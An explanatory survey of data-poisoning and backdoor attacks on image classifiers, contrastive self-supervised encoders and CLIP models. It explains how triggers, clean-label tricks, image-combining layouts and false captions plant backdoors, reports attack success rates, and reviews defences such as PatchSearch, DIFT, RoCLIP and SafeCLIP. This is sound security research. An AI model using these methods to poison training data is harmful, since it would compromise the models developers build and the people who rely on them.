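A photograph of a frog with the trigger and the label "bird" works like the stop signs with stickers described earlier, because the trigger is the only feature that predicts the wrong label. The model can reduce its loss on the poisoned images only by memorising each one or by using the trigger. If the attacker has drawn the images from many classes, they have little in common besides the trigger, so the model learns a rule that works on frogs, trucks and cats. It also tends to learn this rule faster than the real task.

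Even very simple models learn the rule. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained logistic regression and two other classical methods on 8,000 images of digits or clothing. With 5% to 20% of the images triggered and relabelled, the ASR was between 96.7% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. When they instead gave the same shares of images random wrong labels and no trigger, accuracy fell by up to 7 points. Those images had no common feature that the model could link to the false labels, so they mostly made it less accurate.

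A person inspecting the training data can catch dirty-label poisoning because the labels are visibly false. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank by loss a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, while a random 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

### Correct labels

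A clean-label attacker who wants "bird" as the target class puts the trigger on photographs of birds and leaves their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues first tried this with the BadNets trigger, and it mostly failed. Even when they put the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The reason lies in how training weights its examples. A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss and the usual conversion, called softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the labelled class $y$ is

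$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. Each update changes the parameters in proportion to derivatives like this one. If the model already recognises the bird and gives the label a probability of 0.99, the derivative is −0.01. If the label is false and its probability is 0.01, the derivative is −0.99, or 99 times as large. A bird that the model recognises therefore has almost no effect on it, with or without a trigger in the corner.

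Turner and colleagues responded by making the birds harder to recognise before they added the trigger. One method used a generative network to shift each image slightly towards another class. The other, borrowed from adversarial examples, made small changes to the pixels that raised the loss of a separate classifier. People could still recognise the bird, so the label stayed correct, but the model could now predict the label more easily from the trigger than from the content. With the pixel changes, 75 images were enough for an ASR above 50% in half of the classes.

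Their measurements support this explanation. The model's loss on the altered images was low when the trigger was present but stayed high throughout training when they removed it, so the model had not learned to recognise those images by their content. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model failed on clean images of that class because it relied entirely on the trigger.

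Making the content harder to classify helps the attack only up to a point. A little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot of noise made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that if an image has no recognisable content left, the model can classify it using even a weak link between trigger and label, and a link that weak can't later override the content of a real photograph.

When the trigger was less visible, 75 images were no longer enough, but the attack worked with 300. Random flips and crops during training made a trigger in a single corner nearly useless, so Turner and colleagues redesigned it to survive them. In most of their experiments, the attacker knows the architecture and has similar data. When the architecture and dataset were both different, the attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than putting the trigger on unaltered images.

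### Poison Frogs: one chosen image and no trigger

A clean-label attack can also target a single test image without planting a backdoor. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that aims to make a model misclassify one chosen image, such as a photograph of an aeroplane, as a frog. The attacker does not alter that photograph at any point. Instead, the attacker slightly changes an ordinary picture of a frog to minimise the sum of its distance from the aeroplane in feature space and its distance from the original frog in pixel space. The result still looks like a frog and is labelled "frog", but its features are close to the aeroplane's. A classifier that learns to call it a frog may then call the aeroplane a frog too.

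Shafahi and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. In all 1,099 trials, each with a different test image, one poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed. They point out that the task favoured the attack, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801) and could fit every example exactly.

When they trained all the layers, a single poisoned image failed because the encoder moved the altered frog back among the other frogs. They needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the chosen test image, a bird, to make the model call that bird a dog about 60% of the time. The overlay resembles a blended trigger, but it appears only in the training data. These networks started from pretrained weights; *MetaPoison* (2020) later achieved clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from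 scratch.

Poison Frogs is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. Its attacker has to know the model's parameters, unlike someone who plants a plain trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) shows that the NIST taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning, clean-label backdoors and targeted poisoning as separate attacks.

### Five hundred poisoned images

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the training set changes 500 images. A dirty-label attacker might add the trigger to 50 images from each class and label them all "bird". Fifty of them are already birds, so 450 labels are false. A clean-label attacker adds the trigger to 500 bird images and keeps their labels.

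In both cases the trigger appears on 500 images, all labelled "bird", so the trigger predicts the label perfectly. The cases differ in how much the model can lower its loss by using the trigger. A model that does not use it might give the true class of every image a probability of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine classes. Its loss would be 0.01 on an image with a correct label and $-\log(0.01/9) = 6.8$ on one with a false label. The 450 mislabelled images would then contribute about 3,061 to the total loss, and the other 49,550 images about 498.

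| | 500 images from all classes, relabelled | 500 images from the target class, labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | 450 | 0 |
| Share of "bird" images with the trigger | 9.2% | 10% |
| Poisoned images' share of the total loss | 86% | 1% |
| Changing inputs | Needed | Needed |
| Changing labels | Needed | Not needed |
| Access to images of the target class | Not needed | Needed |
| Knowledge of the model | Not needed | Not needed for a plain trigger; a similar model helps to make the content harder |
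| Adding the trigger to later inputs | Needed | Needed |

A clean-label attacker also can't poison more images than the target class contains. This limit is 10% of the data here, but only 1% in CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images into a hundred classes.

The dirty-label attacker needs far fewer than 500 images, since Turner and colleagues needed only 75. Results for the clean-label attacker vary. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment with randomly chosen images. The ASR was 37% for a BadNets trigger and 53% for a blended one, though another table in the paper gives 20% for the BadNets trigger. At the same poisoning rate, Li and colleagues measured 31.5% and 66.7% for two clean-label attacks and 99.2% for a dirty-label attack with a different kind of trigger.

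In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two other clean-label attacks reached success rates of 48% and 1.8% after poisoning a tenth of the target class. A rate as low as 1.8% may mean there is no backdoor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which studies attackers who can change only the labels, found that even a model trained on clean labels mistook 6.1% of dog images with the trigger for cats.

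### Clean-label attacks in 2025 and 2026

An attacker can choose images that are already hard to classify instead of making images harder. Wu and colleagues first trained a model and recorded how often it misclassified each image after getting it right earlier in training, and which classes it confused the image with. Poisoning 500 images selected this way raised the ASR from 37% to 82% for the BadNets trigger and from 53% to 85% for the blended one. The selection requires more access than a random choice, because the attacker needs a copy of the training set or something close to it.

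Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, improved the trigger instead. They mathematically derived a faint pattern that differs as much as possible from how natural photographs vary, so that it stands out against any content. They did this without training a model or looking at any data, and the attacker needs only some images of the target class to add the pattern to. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave an ASR of 95.7%, and one gave 74.4%.

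Under the same limits on visibility and number of images, the attack of Turner and colleagues reached 0.6%, and the best of the eight earlier attacks reached 10%. A ninth attack, which edits the content of the image and had no limit on visibility, reached 35%. Some of the earlier attacks were designed for much looser limits, so the comparison probably understates their strength. For an attack called Narcissus, Yang and colleagues measured 0.5% with 20 images, while Wu and colleagues report 96% with two carefully selected ones.

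Checkerboard is less effective on larger images. On a hundred ImageNet classes, it reached an ASR of 84% with 520 poisoned images and 59% with 460. The 520 images are only 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. Yang and colleagues also found it less effective on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The ASR there was 36% with 20 poisoned images and 54% with 100. *HalluProbe* (November 2026) still described clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones, though harder to notice.

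## Backdoors in contrastive learning from unlabelled images

An attacker who poisons unlabelled images cannot tie the trigger to a label, but can still choose which images carry it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) put a small patch only on photographs of the target class. (Self-supervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, and contrastive learning is one form of it.) Later papers call this attack SSL-Backdoor. Its poisoned images look like those of a clean-label attack, but nobody labels them before the encoder trains on them.

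### How the trigger becomes part of a class

Suppose the target class is "Rottweiler". The backdoor then forms in five steps.

1. The attacker adds the patch to photographs of Rottweilers and publishes them, and a crawler collects them for the training set.
2. If the patch survives random cropping, both augmented views of a photograph show it along with some part of the dog.
3. The contrastive loss pulls the features of the two views together. The patch looks almost the same in both, whereas one view may show the dog's head and the other its back. Detecting the patch is therefore an easy way to match them.
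4. The patch appears only on Rottweilers, so the encoder places it close to the other features of Rottweilers.
5. A downstream classifier, trained on clean and correctly labelled photographs, learns which region of the feature space belongs to Rottweilers. A cat with the patch lands in that region, and the classifier answers "Rottweiler".

Saha and colleagues offer steps 3 and 4 as a hypothesis. They tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. They put the patch on about 650 images, half of the target class and 0.5% of the dataset, then trained a linear probe on a small set of clean labelled images. They then added the patch to the 5,000 validation images and counted how many of the 4,950 from other classes the probe assigned to the target class.

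Over ten pairs of class and trigger, the count averaged 461 with the contrastive method MoCo v2, an attack success rate (ASR) of 9%, and 1,442 with BYOL, an ASR of 29%. Encoders trained on clean data averaged 23 with MoCo v2 and 15 with BYOL. Clean accuracy did not fall. The count varied widely between target classes. With BYOL, it was 289 for "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 for "gas mask".

Some of their other results fit the hypothesis. The attack barely worked on two older self-supervised methods, which train encoders to solve image puzzles or predict how far an image has been rotated and do not pull views together. These methods also produced much weaker encoders, with about 20% accuracy, so they may have learned less of everything. When Saha and colleagues spread the patch over 6,500 images from all classes, accuracy on triggered images fell by about five points. Patching 650 images from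 a single class had caused roughly the same drop in MoCo v2, so the trigger does more damage per image when it always appears with the same class.

The attack works better when the victim trains the probe on more clean labelled images. When Saha and colleagues used ten times as many, the count for BYOL rose from 1,442 to 1,872. The extra labels help the probe locate the target class more accurately in feature space, and the backdoored encoder already places triggered images in that region.

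### When cropping removes the trigger

Cropping can often remove the patch from both views, in which case the encoder gets an ordinary picture of a dog and learns nothing about the trigger. In an image 32 pixels wide, a square crop 23 pixels wide covers about half the image and has 10 × 10 = 100 possible positions. A small patch in the corner fits entirely inside the crop in only one of them, so two independent crops would both contain the whole patch once in 10,000 pairs. A small patch in the centre would be in every crop. Real training uses crops of many sizes, so the odds for the corner are better, but still poor.

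*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of patch position on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. A patch in a random position gave an attack success rate of 33%, while the same kind of patch fixed in the lower right corner gave 10.5%, which is about chance level. The paper shares some authors with *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*.

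Cropping may also remove the patch from only one view, so that the loss pulls a dog with the patch towards a dog without it. Such pairs taught the association between patch and dog poorly in a test by Saha and colleagues. When they gave MoCo v2 the patched photograph for one view and the clean original for the other, the number of triggered images assigned to the target class dropped from 461 to 52. This is probably because both views still show the dog, so the encoder can match them by the dog alone, and the patch only hinders the match by making the views differ.

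### A trigger spread over the whole image

Because cropping can remove a patch, Li and colleagues replaced it with a trigger that covers the whole image, so any crop contains some of it. Their attack, CTRL, strengthens certain frequencies in the image's colour channels, which adds a repeating pattern that people can hardly see. As in SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class.

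With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (1%), the attack success rate was 85% for SimCLR, 62% for BYOL and 75% for SimSiam. The abstract gives at least 99%, but this requires a stronger pattern in the test images than in the main experiments. The attack was much weaker on ImageNet-100, where the success rate was 20% to 39%. The rate also depended on the network, and was only 38% for one small architecture with SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

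Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. They assume that the features of a triggered image are a weighted average of the features of the clean image $x$ and those of the trigger $r$:

$$f(x^{\star}) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of the features, between 0 and 1. Write $u$ for the features of the clean image and $v$ for those of the trigger, with a plus sign for the second view. The similarity of the two views is then

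$$(1-\alpha)^2\, u \cdot u^{+} \;+\; \alpha^2\, v \cdot v^{+} \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(u \cdot v^{+} + v \cdot u^{+})$$

The first term compares the clean image with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last compares the image with the trigger. Training raises the whole sum, so it should also raise the last term and move the trigger closer to the target class.

This argument has a gap, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. If the trigger has the same share in both views, the views can match perfectly while the trigger's features stay at right angles to those of the class, so training doesn't bring the two together. In this model, it does so only when the shares differ, for instance because one crop shows plain background and the other shows the object. If the trigger's shares are 20% and 80%, right angles give a similarity of only 0.47, and training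 can raise it by moving the trigger's features towards those of the class. The algebra is best read as an illustration. Li and colleagues' measurements of how far triggered images and the target class overlap in feature space are stronger evidence.

Another augmentation can still destroy a trigger that survives cropping. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), Chen, Gui and colleagues, a different team from the SimCLR researchers, repeated CTRL with blur among the augmentations. The original SimCLR used blur, but Li and colleagues had left it out. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the ASR was 22%, and it rose to 81% when Chen and colleagues removed the blur. On ImageNet-100, the ASR was below 5% for all four contrastive methods.

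A trigger that resembles an augmentation, such as a slight shift in colour, works poorly because contrastive training teaches the encoder to ignore such changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, proved that a perfectly trained encoder cannot hold a backdoor whose trigger is one of the training augmentations.

### Two pictures in one image

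*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) uses cropping rather than trying to withstand it. The attack joins two pictures into one image, so that one random crop may show the first picture and the other crop the second. The contrastive loss then treats two unrelated pictures as views of the same thing and pulls their features together.

The original attack is targeted poisoning and has no trigger. Each poisoned image contains two pictures, one of the photograph the attacker wants the model to misclassify and one of the target class. Liu and colleagues added 500 such images to CIFAR-10, again 1%, using only 50 different pictures of the target class. For a single chosen photograph, the attack succeeded in five to nine trials out of ten, depending on the downstream classifier's task. When they trained without random cropping, it succeeded in one trial out of ten.

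The attack can also create a backdoor if the chosen photograph is replaced with pictures from many other classes, all with a trigger. When the target class was "aeroplane", the downstream classifier labelled 96.5% of triggered test images as aeroplanes.

Chen and colleagues developed this idea into an attack called Noisy Alignment. They calculated the image layout that makes random cropping most likely to produce one view with the trigger on an unrelated picture and another with only the target class. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, about 650 such images (0.5%) gave an ASR of 84.8%, compared with 50.9% for SSL-Backdoor. Across four contrastive methods, Noisy Alignment's ASR ranged from 65% to 97%, although on BYOL it was only one point higher than SSL-Backdoor's. BadEncoder, a model-release attack whose objective Noisy Alignment was designed to imitate with data alone, reached 94% to 98%.

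The attack nearly failed when Saha and colleagues put the trigger in only one view, but Noisy Alignment succeeds with this setup because the triggered view shows something different. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, that view still showed the dog, so the encoder didn't need the trigger. In Noisy Alignment, it shows a panda or a tree, and the trigger is the only thing that all these pictures share. The encoder can match them to the target class only by relying on the trigger and giving less weight to the panda. Chen and colleagues argue that giving less weight to the panda matters as much as relying on the trigger, because a triggered panda whose features still look like a panda's will often be classified correctly.

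Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Saha and colleagues measured 9% for SSL-Backdoor, while Chen and colleagues measured 51% with the same dataset, poisoning rate and contrastive method. Chen and colleagues' encoders were more accurate (68% against 50%), which suggests that longer or better training also strengthens the backdoor, but neither paper isolates the cause.

### Whether these attacks are label-free

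An attacker who poisons unlabelled training data supplies no labels but must still know which images show the target class. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put the trigger only on images of that class, which the researchers could identify because their benchmarks come with labels. A real attacker has to recognise the images or search for them by name, which is easy for Rottweilers but could be difficult for a type of tumour or a particular machine part.

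The attacks that combine images need far fewer examples because they can reuse each one many times. Liu and colleagues used 50 examples. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an ASR above 90% with three examples and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. When Chen and colleagues reproduced an improved version of its attack, CorruptEncoder, they got an ASR of only 20% to 55% on ImageNet-100.

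The attacker must also guess what the encoder's users will classify. Li and colleagues poisoned one dataset with "truck" as the target class, then trained the downstream classifier on another dataset that lacked that class. Triggered images tended to be classified as similar things, such as buses and trains, so the attacker no longer controlled the exact label. The backdoor still reduced accuracy. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56% on clean images and 21% on triggered ones.

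An attacker who only wants triggered images assigned to a broad category, such as cats, may need to know only that the images they poison belong to that category. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on a tenth of the images in each of ten classes of cat, from Persian cats to jaguars. Of the ten classes the resulting model most often assigned to triggered images, five were cats.

### One per cent of what?

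SSL-Backdoor and CTRL poison images from a single class, as clean-label attacks do. In a dataset with $K$ classes of equal size, poisoning a fraction $p$ of the dataset therefore means poisoning a fraction $pK$ of that class.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | 1% of the dataset | Compared with one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | a tenth |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 500 | all of it |
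| ImageNet-100 | 100 | about 1,300 | about 1,300 | all of it |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 | about 13,000 | ten times its size |

Li and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 69% on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 1%, which amounts to as many poisoned images as there are images in the target class. They describe this as a tiny fraction of the training data, which is true, but an attacker who had to alter existing images would need control of every image in the target class. Saha and colleagues explicitly state that 0.5% of ImageNet-100 is half of the class, and they treat 1% as an upper bound because no images of the class are left. At that bound, the ASR for MoCo v2 rose from 9% to 34%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the attack had almost no effect.

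Some of the reported percentages are also wrong. Li and colleagues give 0.5% of CIFAR-10 as 100 images, but it is 250. Chen and colleagues describe about 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images as 0.5% of the dataset, but that is 5%, or half as many images as one class contains.

None of these percentages applies directly to web data. Suppose a collection of 400 million images includes 4,000 of Rottweilers, or one in 100,000. A poisoning rate of 0.5% would take two million poisoned images, 500 times the number of Rottweiler pictures. Poisoning half of the class would take 2,000. If the absolute number of poisoned images matters instead, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, about 650 might be enough. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 3,000, and the experiments do not show which estimate is right.

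Saha and colleagues expect that a few hundred poisoned images could be enough in a much larger dataset, but the attack was weak in their one larger test. They put the trigger on every Rottweiler in the full ImageNet, about 1,300 images or 0.1% of the dataset. The model classified only about 2% of triggered images from other classes as Rottweilers, compared with 9% in ImageNet-100 with half as many poisoned images. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the full ImageNet has many other dog breeds and the model also classified triggered images as those.

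Rare subjects are probably the most exposed, since an attacker can supply most of the pictures of them. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) added 700 triggered pictures of one target food to ImageNet-100, which had no class for that food. A downstream classifier for 101 kinds of food then labelled 63% of triggered images of other foods as the target food.

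### Removing the poison

The most direct defence is to train without random cropping, but this reduces accuracy too much. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it cut the attack success rate of Noisy Alignment from 82% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 66% to 36%.

Saha and colleagues instead trained a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on clean images only. The trigger never appears in those images, so the new encoder has no chance to learn it. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, the number of triggered images assigned to the target class fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy fell from 50% to 45%. With a twentieth of ImageNet-100, accuracy fell to 32%. A developer who scraped the dataset because clean data was scarce may have even less clean data than that.

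PatchSearch, the method of Tejankar and colleagues, needs neither labels nor trusted data. The defender first trains an encoder on the poisoned dataset and groups the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. For a sample of images, the method finds the small region that most affects which cluster the image belongs to. It then pastes that region onto other images and counts how many switch to the same cluster. A trigger will move many more images than an ordinary region, such as a piece of a dog's ear. The method concentrates on the most suspicious clusters, so it scores only about 6% of the dataset. The defender then uses the 20 highest-scoring regions as examples for a classifier that searches all the images for the trigger, removes the images it flags, and trains a new encoder on the rest.

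PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisoned images when the poisoning rate was 0.5% and the encoder was a vision transformer. Slightly more than half of the 1,567 images it removed were clean, but this hardly mattered in a dataset of 127,000. The attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for an encoder trained only on clean images, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

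Tejankar and colleagues also tried an augmentation called i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into each training image. Used alone, it cut the ASR to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy by five points. A developer might therefore want it even without any fear of poisoning, which is unusual for a defence.

PatchSearch works only if the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the images. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so there is no small region to find. The backdoor must also be strong enough in the first encoder for PatchSearch to detect it. With MoCo v2 on a smaller network it was too weak, so Tejankar and colleagues had to use the list of suspect images from the vision transformer.

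*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches for dense groups of image features while the encoder is still training. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their features tend to lie unusually close together whatever the trigger looks like. Some clean images also form dense groups, so DIFT compares the images it finds with a few trusted images from each class and keeps as suspects only those far from all the trusted ones. It then adds other images that resemble the remaining suspects, briefly trains the encoder to push all of these apart, and finishes training on the rest of the data.

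Against CTRL at a poisoning rate of 1%, DIFT cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR from 99.0% to 2.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On ImageNet-100, the ASR fell from 49.1% to 5.3%, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. Pushing the suspected images apart was essential, because without that step the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%, even though DIFT had already identified the poisoned images.

DIFT requires the defender to control the training, so someone who downloads a finished encoder cannot use it. It also needs ten clean images from each class. These are easy to collect for CIFAR-10, but for a general collection of web images someone would first have to decide what the classes are. Zhu and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% throughout. On two of their three datasets, that is as many poisoned images as the target class contains. According to their mathematical analysis, poisoned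 images are farther apart when there are fewer of them, so an attacker who poisons a smaller share of the data may be harder to detect.

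## Backdoors in models trained on image-caption pairs

Backdoors in CLIP are hard to classify as either supervised or contrastive. CLIP learns to match images to their captions using a contrastive loss, but a false caption works much like a false label.

### How a caption acts as a label

Take a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and those of caption $j$. CLIP's loss is

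$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ki}/\tau)}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it picks the right image for caption $i$.

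As in InfoNCE, both halves are cross-entropy losses, and in the left-hand one the image's own caption is the label. If $q_i$ is the probability of that caption and $\ell_i$ the loss on it, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (s_{ii}/\tau)} = q_i - 1$$

which has the same form as the derivative for a supervised classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch holds three pairs and $\tau = 0.1$. A photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other two. The model gives its caption a probability of 0.987, and the derivative is −0.013. A photograph of a cat comes with a false caption about bananas. Its similarity to that caption is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the dog's caption and 0.1 for the remaining one. The false caption gets a probability of 0.107, and the derivative is −0.89, about 67 times as large. A false caption therefore has the same advantage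 for the attacker as a false label.

One difference remains, because a false caption acts only on CLIP's features. The attacker controls where an image lands in feature space but has no say in how somebody later turns those features into a class. (The same poisoned encoder can even be vulnerable in zero-shot use and not with a linear probe.)

### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison models trained on image-caption pairs, in 2021. They trained CLIP-style models on the 3 million captioned images of CC3M and on a 15-million-image subset of YFCC.

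Each targeted poisoning trial used a random photograph and a random ImageNet class, such as "basketball". The attacker added copies of the photograph to the training data, each with a caption that mentioned basketball. Three such pairs among the 3 million in CC3M, or 0.0001%, made the zero-shot classifier put the photograph in the chosen class, out of 1,000, 40% of the time. On YFCC, 15 pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

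To plant a backdoor, the attacker put the same small patch, covering about 0.5% of the image, in the corner of many different photographs and gave each one a caption that named the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of CC3M, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 50%.

The backdoor is also visible in the features, because the encoder had come to represent images with the patch largely by the patch itself. Pairs of random natural images had an average similarity of about 0.1, while pairs of images with the patch averaged 0.78, five standard deviations higher.

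Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours, so Carlini and Terzis used this gap in similarity instead of the ASR in their remaining experiments. The gap shows that triggered images resemble one another and so are likely to end up in the same class, but not necessarily the class the attacker wanted. By this measure, models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did. The patch had no effect when it was two pixels wide but did at four.

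Unexpectedly, the best placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75, the attack worked only if the patch was always in the same corner. With more than about 300, random positions worked much better, and the patch then triggered the backdoor anywhere in the image.

### Why the captions vary

Training can bring a photograph of a cat and a caption about basketball together by moving the photograph's features towards the caption's, the caption's features towards the photograph's, or both. An attacker who wants the photograph misclassified needs the image encoder to change. If only the text encoder changes, the caption's features move towards those of cat photographs, but the features of the class description "a photo of a basketball" may stay where they were, in which case the classifier still recognises the cat.

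Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the photograph with many different captions, so that the image encoder could match them by moving one embedding, while the text encoder would have to move the embedding of every caption. Most of the captions came from the dataset, where they also accompany their true images, and those clean pairs presumably help keep the captions' embeddings in place. In the backdoor attack, the photographs also vary and share only the patch, so the simplest way to match them all to basketball captions is to respond to the patch.

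An attacker could also aim at the text encoder. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that this is possible but published no results for it.

### Why so few examples are enough

Earlier clean-label attacks needed about 1% of the training data on average, a hundred times the 0.01% that was enough here. The false captions explain part of the difference, because a clean-label attacker works with examples that the model can already classify, and these hardly change it. Clean-label attackers accept that handicap because people review the labels of curated datasets. Nobody reviews captions from the web, so an attacker can use false ones.

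Much of the rest comes from the size of the dataset. A dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, the closer comparison, worked with 75 images, or 0.15% of the data. That is a higher percentage than 0.01% but fewer images than 300. Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset while keeping 300 poisoned images, and the effect was the same with 50,000 pairs as with 3 million. In the smallest dataset, those 300 images were 0.6% of the data, which is not far from the 1% of earlier attacks.

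This partly matches the later finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. With 75 poisoned images, the effect held up to about a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. The largest dataset tested was also less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's training set.

Targeted poisoning needs few examples, even in absolute terms. The clean-label attack Poison Frogs has to work by altering other images, and it needed about 50 of them to target one photograph. With captions, the attacker can put the photograph itself into the training data under a false description, and the model only has to memorise that pair. Carlini and Terzis add that contrastive models fit their training data more closely, relative to new data, than supervised classifiers do.

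Backdoor attacks can also use true captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, the equivalent of a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.07%, the ASR was 95% with a ResNet-50 image encoder but only 19% with a vision transformer. With false captions, a rate of 0.01% was enough for an ASR of 100% on the ResNet-50. Attacks with true captions matter in practice because attackers who buy expired domains control the images but not the captions.

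### Poisoning the text

Most backdoor research on CLIP has put the trigger in the image. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks through the captions instead. This helps the attacker because websites often crop or compress images, which can damage a trigger, but usually copy text unchanged.

Yao and colleagues' targeted attack follows the same plan as the one from 2021 but uses better captions. A caption that names the target class may also describe a background that has little to do with it, which weakens the association, so they rank captions by how well the background fits the class. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than the 30 that one attack might need, so a text generator writes more, guided by the image that belongs to each selected caption.

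The models were trained on a million pairs from CC3M, with 24 chosen photographs each given 35 false captions. The attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 photographs (96%), compared with 15 for an earlier method that used existing captions. Removing either the ranking or the generator lowered the success rate to between 83% and 88%.

The backdoor attacks put the trigger, a word or a sentence, in the text. Each poisoned pair combines a photograph of a boat with a caption about something else, to which the trigger has been added. The aim is for the model to return boats for any image search that contains the trigger. With a word as the trigger, 100 poisoned pairs put a boat at the top of the results for 93% of triggered queries. With a sentence, the figure was 99%. It was 0.4% without poisoning, and 72% and 64% when the captions were chosen at random.

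In zero-shot classification the developer normally writes the class descriptions, so an outsider would have few chances to use a text trigger there.

### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

A developer who trains CLIP on untrusted data can try to stop the poison from taking effect, but none of the methods below helps against a model-release attack such as BadCLIP.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced a defence called RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of random captions about 2% the size of the dataset. On every third pass through the data, it matches each image to the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own caption. A clean photograph of a deer will usually be matched to another caption about deer. A photograph of a deer with a false caption about trucks will also tend to be matched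 to a caption about something other than trucks, because early in training the model has not yet learned to link that photograph to trucks. RoCLIP also augments both images and captions.

On a million pairs from CC3M, this defense cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 images to 2 of 16, and the ASR of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. The augmentations account for much of the protection. In a smaller test, augmentation alone lowered the backdoor's ASR from 42% to 0.3%, and the pool alone lowered it to 0.7%. Only the pool, with or without augmentation, stopped targeted poisoning completely there.

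RoCLIP can be expensive in accuracy. When the same researchers strengthened it to withstand a poisoning rate of 0.05%, by using the pool in every second pass, zero-shot accuracy on ten benchmarks fell by 9.7 points on average. They report this in the paper on their next defence, SafeCLIP, *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024). They had also found that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack to succeed, so SafeCLIP tries to keep those pairs away from the CLIP loss from the beginning:

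1. For five passes, it trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Cats gather near other cats and captions about planes near other captions about planes, and nothing yet links a cat to a false caption about a plane.
2. It applies the CLIP loss to all pairs once, with updates about a hundredth of the normal size. This links large groups of images and captions but has little effect on isolated mismatches.
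3. It measures the similarity between each image and its caption and marks as safe only the pairs that very probably belong to the high-similarity group. In the million pairs from CC3M, these were 11% of the data.
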